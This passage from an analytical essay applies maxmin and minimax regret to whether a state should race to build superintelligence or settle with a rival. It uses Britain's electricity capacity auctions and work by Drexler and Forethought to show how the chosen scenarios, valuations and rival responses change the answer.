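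The combination is most plausible when the state divides its effort by subject. It could agree to limits on superintelligence while competing over commercial products, much as Beall proposed. Each part could keep most of its value if inspectors could tell permitted work from forbidden work. This would be hard if both used the same chips and training methods, because progress on commercial models would also be progress toward the restricted systems.

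A state could also adjust how it divides its effort over time, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. A planner who treats successive groups of people can start with a mixture of treatments, see which does better and adjust the shares for the next group. Similarly, a state might begin with limited racing and a partial agreement, and change the balance as it learned whether the race was winnable. The planner can correct a mistake with the next group, but if a decisive lead is permanent, a state that learns too late that it should have raced may have no chance to use what it learned.

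## How the answer changes with the futures considered

Adding a future can change the result under either rule, whereas adding an option that nobody adopts can change it only under minimax regret. For someone who uses probabilities, an unlikely future has little effect unless its payoffs are extreme. Neither minimax regret nor maxmin uses probabilities, so any future on the list can decide the result, however unlikely it is. The running example lists only two futures and leaves out some of the outcomes that people most fear from a race.

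### Adding one future at a time

Each row of the table adds one future to the original two, in which racing yields 100 or 10 and settling yields 50. In cells with two figures, the one for racing comes first.

| Future added | Payoffs in that future | Worst payoffs | Largest regrets | Maxmin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10, 50 | 40, 50 | Settle | Race |
| The state's race causes a mild loss of control | 5, 50 | 5, 50 | 45, 50 | Settle | Race |
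| The state's race causes a severe loss of control | −40, 50 | −40, 50 | 90, 50 | Settle | Settle |
| A catastrophe comes whatever the state does | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | 40, 50 | Tie | Race |
| The rival breaks the settlement, and a settler keeps something | 60, 20 | 10, 20 | 40, 50 | Settle | Race |
| The rival breaks the settlement, and a settler keeps nothing | 60, 0 | 10, 0 | 40, 60 | Race | Race |

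Suppose first that the state's own race could end in a loss of control worth c, which settling would avoid. Racing has a regret of s − c in that future, and the largest regret from settling is still w − s. If c is below the value of an ordinary failed race, minimax regret favours settling when

s − c > w − s, or c < 2s − w,

which in the running example means when c is below 0. The value of an ordinary failure no longer matters. Adding one unit to the value of winning lowers the threshold by one, and adding one unit to the settlement raises it by two. Maxmin favours settling whatever c is, because the new future can only lower the worst payoff from racing.

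The formula does not include the chance of losing control. The median researcher in the large survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disempowerment from AI at 5 per cent, so such a future would be hard to leave off the list, and most people would value it far below 0. An advocate of racing who relies on minimax regret therefore has to argue either that the state could not lose control or that the same disaster would happen if the state settled.

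If the disaster would happen anyway, it adds no regret, and minimax regret still favours racing. Maxmin produces a tie at −100, which a difference of one unit in either direction would break, as in the pandemic example. A maxmin chooser could dismiss a pandemic as irrelevant to AI policy, but not an AI catastrophe, which is what the debate is about. Comparing the second-worst payoffs would break an exact tie, here in favour of settling, but would not help if the worst payoffs differed by even one unit.

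Settling might also make a catastrophe less severe without preventing it. If the catastrophe yields −100 after a race and −70 after a settlement, racing has a regret of 30 there, but the settlement would have to save more than 50 to change the result. Two ministers could therefore agree on how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe would be, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much of the harm their own country's restraint would prevent.

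In the last kind of future in the table, the rival signs a settlement and breaks it. A state that raced is in a fairly strong position and gets 60, and a state that held back gets less. If the state that held back gets 20, the two rules still disagree, but if it gets nothing, both favour racing. Maxmin switches to favouring racing once the payoff for holding back falls below 10, the value of a failed race.

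Minimax regret already favoured racing, but even when a settlement is good enough to be the minimax regret choice, adding a future in which the rival cheats can change that choice to racing. Let r be the payoff from racing against a rival that would have cheated, and b the payoff from settling and being betrayed. The switch occurs when r − b is greater than s − f. With a settlement worth 60 and r also 60, this happens when b falls below 10, the same point as under maxmin. A settlement that lets each side keep enough capacity to recover from betrayal is therefore more attractive under both rules, because it raises b. A fixed list of futures cannot represent the possibility that the rival's cheating depends on what the state does.

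*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. In the bottom row, both favour racing, maxmin because racing has the higher worst payoff (10 against 0) and minimax regret because it has the lower maximum regret (40 against 60).

When the list contains both a severe loss of control and a settlement that leaves a betrayed state with nothing, both rules again favour settling. Racing has a worst payoff of −40 and a largest regret of 90, compared with 0 and 60 for settling. To reverse this, advocates of racing would have to describe a worse betrayal, with a payoff below −30 under minimax regret or below −40 under maxmin. Their opponents could then describe a worse loss of control. The result depends on which side can defend the more extreme scenario, even if both are very unlikely.

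### Why so few futures matter

Each result in the table depends on at most two futures. Minimax regret compares only the largest regret of each option, and maxmin compares only the worst payoff of each, so either rule needs at most one future per option. A government choosing between five policies might list a hundred futures, but under either rule it could delete all except the five that determine these values and still make the same choice.

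Anderson and Zachary prove a similar result for a planner who must set n quantities that can vary continuously, such as the capacities of n power lines. Under both maxmin and minimax regret, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the decision, and the planner could discard the rest without changing it.

The result has three conditions. Any blend of two feasible decisions must also be feasible. Every selection of scenarios must have a single best decision. And each scenario's cost or regret must be quasiconvex, meaning that the decisions keeping it below any given level form a set without gaps or dents. When the decision is a single quantity, the cost or regret must fall to a low point and then rise, without falling again.

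The proof starts from the best decision, where several scenarios tie for the largest regret. If the planner could move in some direction and lower the regret in all of them, the decision would not be the best one. So every possible move must fail to lower the regret in at least one of the tied scenarios. With one quantity, the planner can only go up or down, and two scenarios are enough to rule out both. With n quantities there are infinitely many directions, but Carathéodory's theorem in geometry shows that n + 1 scenarios are enough to rule them all out.

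A state that can divide its effort between racing and settling is choosing one quantity, the share x that goes into racing. If payoffs are linear, as before, its regret is 50(1 − x) in the winnable future and 40x if the race fails. A loss of control worth −40 adds a regret of 90x. The largest regret is smallest when

50(1 − x) = 90x, or x = 5/14,

so the state puts about 36 per cent of its effort into racing, down from 56 per cent. The ordinary failed race has dropped out, since 40x is always less than 90x. The state could add twenty other ways of failing, and none would affect the share as long as each was better than −40. If it also had to choose how much to spend on safety research, at most three futures would matter.

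The n + 1 limit does not apply to yes-or-no decisions. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which minimax regret rejects all three projects. Removing any one scenario leads the planner to accept some projects, and the set differs each time. All five scenarios therefore matter, whereas at most four would matter if the planner were choosing three continuous quantities. Choosing between racing and settling is also a yes-or-no decision, but it has only two options, so at most two futures matter.

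Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with a "similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios". One of the main attractions of minimax regret for public bodies is that it gives them a clear procedure and protects them from accusations of favouritism. The arbitrary choice weakens this attraction, because the procedure is clear only after someone has chosen the scenarios.

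### Britain's electricity capacity auctions

Britain's Capacity Market is a rare case where we can see this happen in a large public decision. Energy UK (2026), the energy industry's trade association, describes the market as the country's main way of ensuring enough reliable electricity at peak demand. Generators, storage firms and others compete in annual auctions for agreements with the National Energy System Operator (NESO). One auction covers a winter about four years ahead, and a smaller one covers the next winter. NESO, like its predecessor National Grid, recommends how much capacity to buy using minimax regret, which it calls least worst regret.

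Anderson and Zachary examine the 2015 recommendation, for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid considered 19 scenarios. Five were core scenarios about how demand and the electricity system might develop, and 14 were variations, such as a harsher winter or less renewable generation. In each, the cost of securing x megawatts was

£17,000 × (expected megawatt-hours of unmet demand) + £49,000 × x.

The £17,000 is the value of lost load, an estimate of what a megawatt-hour of unmet demand costs consumers. The £49,000 is the cost of providing one more megawatt of capacity for the winter. An extra megawatt meets one more megawatt-hour of demand in every hour of shortage, so it is worth buying if the expected shortage exceeds 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9 hours. This is close to the legal reliability standard of three hours a year, which the government derived from estimates of the same two quantities.

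Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts (GW), and two of the 19 scenarios determined that figure. These two, both among the 14 variations, had the highest and lowest costs. Changing the other 17 would not have changed the figure unless one of them had become more extreme than these two. Anderson and Zachary also show that, when scenarios differ mainly in average demand, any scenario whose demand lies between the others can be left out. The forecast that most experts thought most likely would therefore have had no effect unless it was also the highest or lowest.

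The two extremes do not have equal influence. Expected unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. If m is the best capacity in a given scenario and λ is the rate of that fall, the cost formula gives a regret of

(49,000/λ) × (e^(−λ(x − m)) + λ(x − m) − 1).

Buying too much adds close to £49,000 of regret for each extra megawatt, but buying too little makes regret grow exponentially. If expected unmet demand at any given capacity is about 55 times as great in the harshest scenario as in the mildest, equalising the two regrets puts the target about 65 per cent of the way from the mildest scenario's best capacity to the harshest one's. The target then rises by 77 per cent of any small increase in the harshest scenario's best capacity, but falls by only 23 per cent of a small decrease in the mildest's. Someone who wanted to influence the target would therefore do better to change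 the harshest scenario.

Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, warned that planners must take great care to identify the two extreme scenarios and ask whether they are reasonable. The government's independent Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews the recommendation each year, raised similar concerns in its *PTE Report 2017* (2017). It quoted an analysis by Wilson and Zachary, which found that the deciding scenarios were often relatively minor and that choosing them was "necessarily subjective". The panel added that planners would be tempted to include as wide a range of scenarios as they could imagine, and that consumers would pay for it.

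The rule has not performed badly. National Grid tested the 2017 recommendation against a thorough analysis of the variations and found it robust, and three reviews have called the government's procurement decisions cost-effective. But the system is very cautious. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025/26* put the expected shortage in its central forecast below 0.1 hours, against the standard of three hours. At that level, an extra megawatt would cost £49,000 and avoid less than £1,700 of lost load. NESO attributes part of the margin to new batteries, more gas-fired generation and another cable to a neighbouring country, so the rule is not the only cause.

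The capacity target also depends on adjustments made outside the rule. In 2025, NESO added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the least worst regret result for the one-year-ahead auction. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025) supported this addition but called it ad hoc. In February 2026, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ, 2026) raised the same auction's target by a further 0.5 GW to 6.3 GW, to allow for technical considerations and capacity that might not materialise.

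NESO again added 0.4 GW in 2026, for a one-year-ahead target of 5.0 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) accepted this premium. It explained that NESO had begun to represent more of the uncertainty about demand and supply with probability distributions around a central forecast, which left fewer separate scenarios for the least worst regret calculation. The calculation then gave a lower target than the government's usual level of caution required, so NESO added the premium manually to make up the difference. The panel urged NESO to clarify how the method would become fully probabilistic, and asked it and the government to consider a more formal way of setting such premiums. In *Security of Electricity Supply*, a letter to NESO, the energy minister (Shanks, 2026) adopted the 5.0 GW target, along with 41.4 GW for the winter of 2030–31.

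The premium suggests that the government's caution had been hidden in the list of scenarios. When the list became shorter, someone had to state that caution as a number. A government that used minimax regret to decide about racing would have the same difficulty, with much less help than electricity planners, who have years of records on weather and demand, an annual outside review and another auction the next year in which to correct a mistake.

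### Giving unlikely futures less influence

One way to reduce the effect of extreme futures is to give them less weight. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015) accepted least worst regret as a conservative approach, but objected to treating a very cold winter as a scenario equal to the others. The three-hour standard is a long-run average that already includes cold winters, so adding one as a separate scenario counted cold winters twice.

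The same problem can arise with a failed race. Suppose the payoff of 10 is an average, and that nine failures in ten are worth 20 and the tenth, a loss of control, is worth −80. If a government lists failure as one future, the regret from racing is 40 and minimax regret favours racing. If it lists the two kinds of failure separately, the regrets from racing are 30 and 130, and the rule favours settling. The second list only describes the same facts in more detail. It would not change a Bayesian's choice, because the expected payoff of a failed race is 10 either way.

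This does not show that the coarser list is better. Someone who favours worst-case reasoning would say that an average hides the outcome the state most needs to avoid. The averaged version also uses probabilities, since someone had to judge that one failure in ten was a loss of control. A government that refuses to use probabilities could not justify averaging, but it would also have no rule for when to stop dividing the futures.

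Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise. Planners could define core scenarios, place extreme variations around each one, and state only that each extreme is less likely than its core scenario. They would then use minimax regret over all the probabilities that fit these statements. When the planner sets n quantities, at most n + 1 core scenarios still matter, but the variations around those scenarios now matter too.

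For racing, suppose a loss of control is at most k times as likely as an ordinary failed race. The highest expected regret from settling is still 50, because nothing rules out the winnable future. The highest from racing comes when the race is certain not to be winnable and the loss of control is as likely as the limit allows:

(40 + k(50 − c))/(1 + k).

This exceeds 50 when c is below −10/k.

| What the government will say about a loss of control | Value of c below which minimax regret favours settling |
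|---|---|
| Nothing about its likelihood | 0 |
| No more likely than an ordinary failure | −10 |
| At most a tenth as likely | −100 |
| At most a hundredth as likely | −1,000 |

The government needs only an upper limit on how likely one kind of failure is relative to another, not an estimate of the chance of winning or the absolute chance of losing control. That limit is still a judgement about probability, but specialists may find it easier to agree on than a forecast of the whole race. Maxmin favours settling in every row, because the expected payoff from a race that is certain to be unwinnable is at most 10 for these values of c.

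British experience with such methods is mixed. Wilson and Zachary proposed keeping least worst regret for the main scenarios and using probabilities for those that were plausible but very unlikely. The Panel of Technical Experts pointed out that this requires probabilities for the events with the least evidence. National Grid tried it and found that it would probably make little difference, because the low probabilities largely offset the high costs. The panel thought any event that seemed likelier than that belonged among the main scenarios. Yet a year earlier the panel had calculated that giving less weight to more extreme variations could change the result substantially. A fully probabilistic method would be harder to follow and would still be subjective, since the planners would have to guess probabilities instead of choosing extremes.

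All these remedies assume that the important futures are on the list. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as the study of "known unknowns", because the chooser has to know which futures are possible. Climate economists have applied minimax regret to a list of six prominent climate models. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) objects that nothing justifies assuming one of the six is correct, since many other models make their own forecasts. It considers letting a future belong to the list to some degree, and adding a residual state to the specified ones.

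A government that added a future called "anything else" to the racing example would have to assign payoffs to it. If either option could yield anything from −100 to 100 there, both would have a worst payoff of −100 and a largest regret of 200. Maxmin and minimax regret would then each produce a tie, whatever the payoffs in the other futures. A catch-all future is useful only if something limits its influence, and any such limit acts partly as a probability.

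### Whose regret counts

Each year the Panel of Technical Experts considers whether the system operator has a conflict of interest. In 2026, as in 2015 and 2025, it noted that the operator would suffer some damage to its reputation from a blackout but pay none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The operator could therefore be expected to give more weight to the risk of shortage than to the savings from buying less. The Panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position, but it assumes that any operator will tend to buy slightly too much.

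The least worst regret formula includes the cost of lost load to consumers and the cost of new capacity, which consumers also pay for, but not the operator's reputation. The operator's own interests can affect the result only through the inputs, above all the scenarios. Because two scenarios determine the result, the operator would need to make only one of them a little more severe to change it.

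A decision to race involves several institutions with different things to lose. Suppose we consider the two original futures and a third, a loss of control worth −100 that settling would avoid. The table shows minimax regret applied to four sets of payoffs.

| Whose losses count | Largest regret from racing | Largest regret from settling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population of the state | 150 | 50 | Settle |
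| A laboratory that loses only its business | 40 | 50 | Race |
| A ministry that the public blames only for missing a winnable race | 0 | 50 | Race |
| A regulator that the public blames only for accidents | 150 | 0 | Settle |

The laboratory's figures differ from the population's only in that its owners are no worse off after a loss of control than after an ordinary failure. In both cases the business is worth 10 and other people bear the rest of the harm. The laboratory could therefore use the same rule and the same futures as the government, do the arithmetic correctly, and reach the opposite answer. The comparison applies best to disasters that don't kill everyone, because the laboratory's owners and staff would share fully in one that did. The ministry and the regulator are extreme cases, but like the electricity operator, each answers for only one kind of mistake.

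Blame may also be a poor guide to the size of a mistake. If a rival won the race, the public could still blame ministers for holding back, but the worst kind of loss of control might leave nobody to blame them for racing. Ministers who thought mainly about how others would later judge them could therefore leave the largest regret out of their calculation.

Governments can partly correct for this by requiring payoffs that reflect the interests of the whole public, as the electricity formula does. They would still depend on laboratories and security agencies for much of the information about which futures are realistic. An outside panel could manage to check the futures that decided the result, since there are only one or two. The British panel does this with access to the operator's modelling, and a panel on AI would need similar access to classified and commercial information.

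A harder question is whether the rule should count people in other countries. The payoffs so far measure how good an outcome is for one state. Suppose a settlement also gives the rival's people 50, but they get 0 if this state wins the race. If both populations count equally, a won race and a settlement both average 50, so a state that settles has no regret in the winnable future. If a failed race leaves both sides with 10, settling has no regret in either of the original futures, and racing still has a regret of 40. A government is unlikely to give a rival's citizens equal weight, but a smaller weight can be enough to favour settling. If the rival's people get a weight of v for every 1 on its own, a won race is worth 100, a settlement 50 + 50v, and a failed race 10 + 10v. The largest regret is then 50 − 50v for settling and 40 + 40v for racing, so minimax regret favours settling when v exceeds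 one ninth.

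## How much more winning is worth than a guaranteed share

In the running example, minimax regret favours racing only because a settlement worth 50 falls just short of the midpoint, 55. Those figures are illustrative, and an even split of the benefits of AI need not be worth half as much as all of them. Its value depends on what the chooser wants the benefits for and on whether the winner of a race would get everything.

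### When AI makes everyone richer

Economists usually assume that extra wealth matters less to someone who already has a lot. They often represent this by measuring value as the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same value.

Suppose AI makes the resources at stake 1,000 times as large as a state's current holdings. If an outcome's value is the base-10 logarithm of the state's resources, measured in multiples of those holdings, full control is worth 3, a guaranteed half is worth 2.7, and a failed race that leaves the state with its current holdings is worth 0. The maximum regret is 0.3 from settling for half and 2.7 from racing, so minimax regret favours settling, as maxmin does. Under minimax regret, the state should accept any share worth more than 1.5, the midpoint between winning and losing the race. That is about 32 times its current holdings, or roughly 3 per cent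 of the total.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to a conference on effective altruism, Drexler (2018) argues that abundance weakens the motive to fight. When two parties divide a fixed total, one can gain only if the other loses. If the total grows by half and one party takes 90 per cent, the other ends up much worse off than before. If it grows 1,000-fold, the party with the remaining 10 per cent is still far richer than today. Taking everything is then worth little more than having a reasonable share, and the attempt provokes conflict, so Drexler concludes that the gains from trying are negative after allowing for the risk.

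On a base-10 logarithmic scale, going from half of the total to all of it is always worth about 0.3, however large the total. Growth in the total instead raises the regret from racing, failing and missing the guaranteed share.

| Total after AI, as a multiple of the state's present holdings | Value of full control | Value of half | Regret from settling | Regret from racing | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
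| 3 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 | Race |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Tie |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Settle |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.70 | Settle |

For two states of equal size, the top row describes growth of 50 per cent in their combined resources, and the tie comes when those resources double. The argument therefore needs far less than 1,000-fold growth, as long as the states make one decision about all the growth. If they reopened the question of how to divide resources after every 50 per cent of growth, they would be in the top row each time. Drexler accepts in his 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, published in AI Prospects, that the argument depends on what is in effect a single decision. He also doubts that one logarithmic scale can describe people's preferences at every level of wealth, because most people would be much keener to double their present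 income than to double a huge windfall.

The argument also depends on how bad a failed race is. If the loser would still have more than a quarter of the enlarged total, the midpoint would be above the value of half, and minimax regret would favour racing. If the loser kept only a tenth of today's holdings, a failed race would be worth −1 and the regret from racing would rise to 3.7. Extinction needs a separately assigned payoff, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

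### When power over the rival is the prize

A state might care only about how strong it is compared with its rival. If winning is worth +1, an even split 0 and losing −1, growth makes no difference, because it doesn't change who is ahead. Settling and racing each have a largest regret of 1, so they tie under minimax regret. Any extra value in winning breaks the tie in favour of racing, while any cost that comes only with racing, such as spending on weapons, breaks it in favour of settling.

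Most states probably care about both wealth and relative power. If a state adds the logarithm of its resources to k times its relative power, then with 1,000-fold growth its regret is 0.3 + k from settling and 2.7 + k from racing. The k cancels out, so the state should settle however much it cares about relative power. To favour racing, it must value dominating its rival more than it dislikes being dominated, by a margin of more than 2.4 on the same scale. Much of the American case for racing is about the danger of a Chinese victory. That danger makes losing worse but doesn't make winning more valuable, so it is a reason to settle if the settlement would hold.

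A settlement is harder to negotiate when states care about relative power. On the logarithmic scale, each side would accept any share above about 3 per cent, so many deals are possible. If only relative power counts, a 45 per cent share is worth −0.1, and a state would rather race than accept it. Both sides can then accept only an exactly equal split, and a state that is ahead today may regard even that as a loss.

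### What states and laboratories value

The table applies the midpoint test to five kinds of chooser. The figures for security and for domination are assumptions made for illustration.

| What the chooser values | Won race | Settlement | Failed race | Regret from settling | Regret from racing | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth, with diminishing value | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | Settle |
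| Being safe from the rival | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Settle |
| Relative power | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Resources, with constant value | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 499 | Race |
| Domination for its own sake | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | Race |

Security is the motive governments mention most. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the usual case for racing assumes that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gains a decisive lead, and the most common fear is that an authoritarian state would use such a lead to dominate the world permanently. A state with this fear mainly wants to avoid being dominated. A settlement that holds would mostly achieve this, so the state should settle unless doing so would leave it less than half as safe as winning would. Drexler's *AI Prospects* goes further, claiming that states with unequal resources can still be secure from one another, though it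 leaves the question for further work. If he is wrong and a settlement would leave each side fearing a sudden attack, its value could fall below that halfway point.

Growth can make everyone richer without changing anyone's rank. In Drexler's talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poor have "only" orbital spacecraft. This would suit someone who wants to keep their rank, but a state that wants to be the single leading power cannot share that position. The essay concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

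The strongest reason to value each additional unit of resources equally may be a desire to shape the long-term future. To someone who wants the world to follow a particular set of values, twice the resources might do twice as much good, however much they already have. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that impartial values may scale with resources in this way. If they do, minimax regret favours racing over an even split by only 500 to 499, so almost any added drawback or danger of racing would reverse the result.

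Moral trade could make half the resources worth nearly as much as all of them, as an example from Forethought shows. Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that resources will turn out to do 100 times as much moral good as usual, while Ben values them equally in either case. Each expects 50 units whatever happens. Ava agrees to give Ben 6 of her units if resources do only the usual amount of good, in exchange for all 50 of his if they do 100 times as much. Her expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, compared with 1,090 if she owned all 100 units. A half share with trade is therefore worth about 95 per cent of full control to her. Two governments that want to impose rival political systems on the same world would have much less to trade.

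Forethought also gives states a reason to doubt that they should want full control. A single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone with no way out, whereas two systems would allow comparison and competition. This argument should appeal to a state that is unsure of its own values, but it may not persuade one sure enough to want to lock them in.

*Against racing to AGI* reports that the laboratory heads Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. Their argument concerns values and national power, but it also serves their companies' interests. Investors can spread their money across several companies, so they may value each extra dollar of one company's profits nearly equally. If every dollar counts equally, a failed race means bankruptcy, and a settlement gives the company half the market, the two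 regrets are equal. A founder who wants to be the person who built AGI may value winning far more than any share of the market.

### Whether the winner would dominate

All these valuations assume that the winner of the race gets a decisive lead. People who expect such a lead argue that large numbers of AGI systems could speed up science and economic growth, and that a huge economic and technological advantage would become a military one. If AI also speeds up its own development, as Brose argues, a small initial lead could grow quickly in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

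*Against racing to AGI* questions whether being first is enough. If AI improves through many small steps, a system at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The leader would then need a large lead, which may be hard to gain. Distillation helps followers catch up, and each advance may cost the leader more than copying it costs a follower. Military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of drones and other weapons, which a state has to manufacture. When the paper appeared in July 2025, most observers put the leading companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 can stop a major state's highest-priority attacks. A state could steal the leader's model, and if theft failed it could sabotage or bomb the data centres.

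The paper accepts that none of these points is conclusive. AI might help companies to secure their systems, and nobody knows how far a state would go to stop a rival. New algorithms could also let the leader pull away faster than computing power alone would allow. The paper answers that an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely, and that if control were lost, nobody would have a decisive lead. An advocate of racing could agree that this is a reason to fear the race, but reply that a winner who kept control might still dominate. Drexler doubts that anyone can be confident of winning, but he also grants that the gap between two sides might grow until one could dominate the other.

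If winning the race gives less power, losing it is also less dangerous, so doubting that the winner could dominate does not automatically favour settling. *Against racing to AGI* lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint, but leaves the rival that held back at 0. Yet a footnote in the paper says that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive lead, since other nations could not be dominated and might catch up. Suppose that in the running example the value of a won race falls from 100 to 70 and the value of a failed one rises from 10 to 40. The midpoint is still 55, and minimax regret still favours racing over a settlement worth 50, because the largest regret is 10 from racing and 20 from settling.

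When the race could also cause a disaster, a less decisive victory strengthens the case for settling. If winning is worth 100, minimax regret favours settling when a loss of control is worth less than 0, and this threshold rises to 30 if winning is worth only 70. A less decisive victory would also make a broken settlement less harmful, because a state that held back could recover.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* represents the dispute with a single number, the winner's advantage, W. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so the winner takes everything if W is 1, and winning and losing are equally good if W is 0. The number reflects how hostile the winner would be, how far the benefits would spread and how quickly AI would produce military power. A catastrophe is worth −C. For a state deciding whether to pause when its rival pauses, the model compares the gain from racing ahead with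 a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. With two equally capable states and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the paper's scale), the formula favours a pause when

C ≥ 2.59W − 1.

The table gives that threshold for three values of W. It also gives the regret from settling if the two sides split the combined value of a safe win and a safe loss equally, so that each gets 1 − W/2.

| Winner's advantage, W | Value of a safe loss | Value of an equal settlement | Regret from settling in the winnable future | Cost of catastrophe above which pausing is better |
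|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is better only when a catastrophe is more than one and a half times as bad as victory is good. If W is 0.4, almost any catastrophe is bad enough. The threshold is lower under minimax regret. If the state's own race could cause the catastrophe and settling would prevent it, the regret from racing is 1 − W/2 + C. This exceeds the regret from settling whenever C is above 0, even if the winner takes everything. The thresholds differ because minimax regret ignores the 15 per cent probability.

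The model also assumes that the race ends when one state builds superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that a losing state might carry on and build its own. If it could do so before the winner disarmed it, W would be lower than the winner's initial advantage suggests.

### Deals made while the outcome is uncertain

A state that knows it will win has little reason to share. Forethought therefore argues that some agreements may be possible only while neither side knows who will win, just as a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes.

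In the main example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. If one gains a decisive lead, it will control 10,000 units and the other will have 1. Both value resources logarithmically and agree on the odds. At even odds, racing is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each side 5,000 is far better for both. A guaranteed 100 units is also the share at which the regret from racing and losing equals the regret from accepting the deal when racing would have won.

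As the odds move away from even, the favourite demands more and less remains to bargain over.

| Chance that the United States wins | Smallest share the United States accepts | Smallest share China accepts | Share left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90 per cent | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 95 per cent | 63.1% | 0.02% | 36.9% |
| 99 per cent | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

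Both sides will accept an even split as long as each has between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning. Waiting tends to leave them less to bargain over. Suppose the odds are even today, and both sides know that next year's intelligence will move them to 90 or 10 per cent with equal probability. The share left to bargain over is 98 per cent now and will be 60 per cent next year in either case. Forethought proves that the expected size of this share never rises with delay if both sides update rationally on the same information. The stronger side might still hold out for better terms, but the weaker side could offer it enough of the larger share available now to make an early deal worthwhile.

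A chooser who follows plain minimax regret switches abruptly from settling to racing. It ignores the odds and accepts any share above 1 per cent in all four rows of the table. But if it decides that it cannot lose, and drops the failed race from its list of futures, racing becomes better than any share in every remaining future. Using a range of probabilities makes the change more gradual. A leader that puts its chance of winning between 80 and 99 per cent has a highest expected regret of 0.30 from an even split and 0.74 from racing, so it settles. If the range is 95 to 99 per cent, the highest expected regret from racing falls to 0.18 and the leader races.

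Forethought's result depends on both sides valuing each extra unit of resources less than the last. If each valued every unit equally, their minimum demands would add up to 10,001 units, one more than exists, and only the costs of the race could make a deal worthwhile. The result is less sensitive to overconfidence. Two states that each put their own chance of winning at 90 per cent would still both accept an even split, but at 95 per cent each would demand at least 6,310 units and no deal could satisfy both.

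An early deal also has to hold if one side later discovers that it could win outright. Sanctions and damage to its reputation would do little to deter a state about to dominate everyone else. Forethought suggests that the parties could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, or jointly build an enforcement body run by AI systems that neither side controls. Growing in step works only if each side can see what the other is building and no single violation is decisive, and a secret programme might break both conditions. A deal could also cover a limited period, much as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, but the parties might then race to be stronger when talks reopened. Forethought is fairly unsure whether any of this would work, but more hopeful than not.

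Signing early also means signing with less understanding. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where most people sold their vouchers for shares in the national wealth almost at once, for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could make a similar mistake by signing a permanent agreement on resources whose uses nobody yet understands. A treaty could include safeguards that Forethought suggests for private deals, such as limits on how much anyone can commit and ways to cancel terms that were clearly unwise when agreed.

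### What evidence could settle the question

Officials could test how a state values winning by asking themselves what is the smallest guaranteed share they would accept instead of a gamble with equal chances of full control and a failed race. An answer near 3 per cent would fit Drexler's picture. An answer near 50 per cent would suggest that relative power matters more, or that each added unit of resources is worth as much as the last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gives some indirect evidence, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other. But Aschenbrenner's point about Cold War treaties suggests that neither was giving up a realistic chance of total victory.

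Evidence about whether winning is decisive would have to come from the race itself. The gap between leaders and followers is more informative when measured in capability than in months, because if AI speeds up AI research, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in what its systems can do. Attempts to steal frontier models would also provide evidence, since large gaps are less likely to last if the attempts succeed than if they keep failing. So would contests between states with better AI and capable opponents, since new weapons, from tanks in the First World War to small drones in recent conflicts, have often performed differently than the armies relying on them expected.

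Much of this evidence would also show who was likely to win. If it showed that leads were growing and followers could not catch up, the leader's odds would improve and the range of acceptable deals would shrink. A state that waited for proof that a lead was decisive before offering to share might find that its rival no longer had a reason to agree.

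## How the rival's response changes the answer

A state that waits before offering to share gives its rival time to change course. The earlier tables could not show this, because both rules treat the future as a fact that the chooser doesn't know and can't affect. That is reasonable for some parts of the problem, such as how hard superintelligence is to build. But the rival decides whether it will also race, and it does so while guessing what the state will do.

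One way to keep both rules is to treat the rival's choice as the future. Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, do this for games in general: each player's options are its own moves, and its possible futures are the other player's moves. In the race, each side either holds back or races. If both hold back, they have a settlement. If only one holds back, its rival has either broken the settlement or never joined it.

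### Three games

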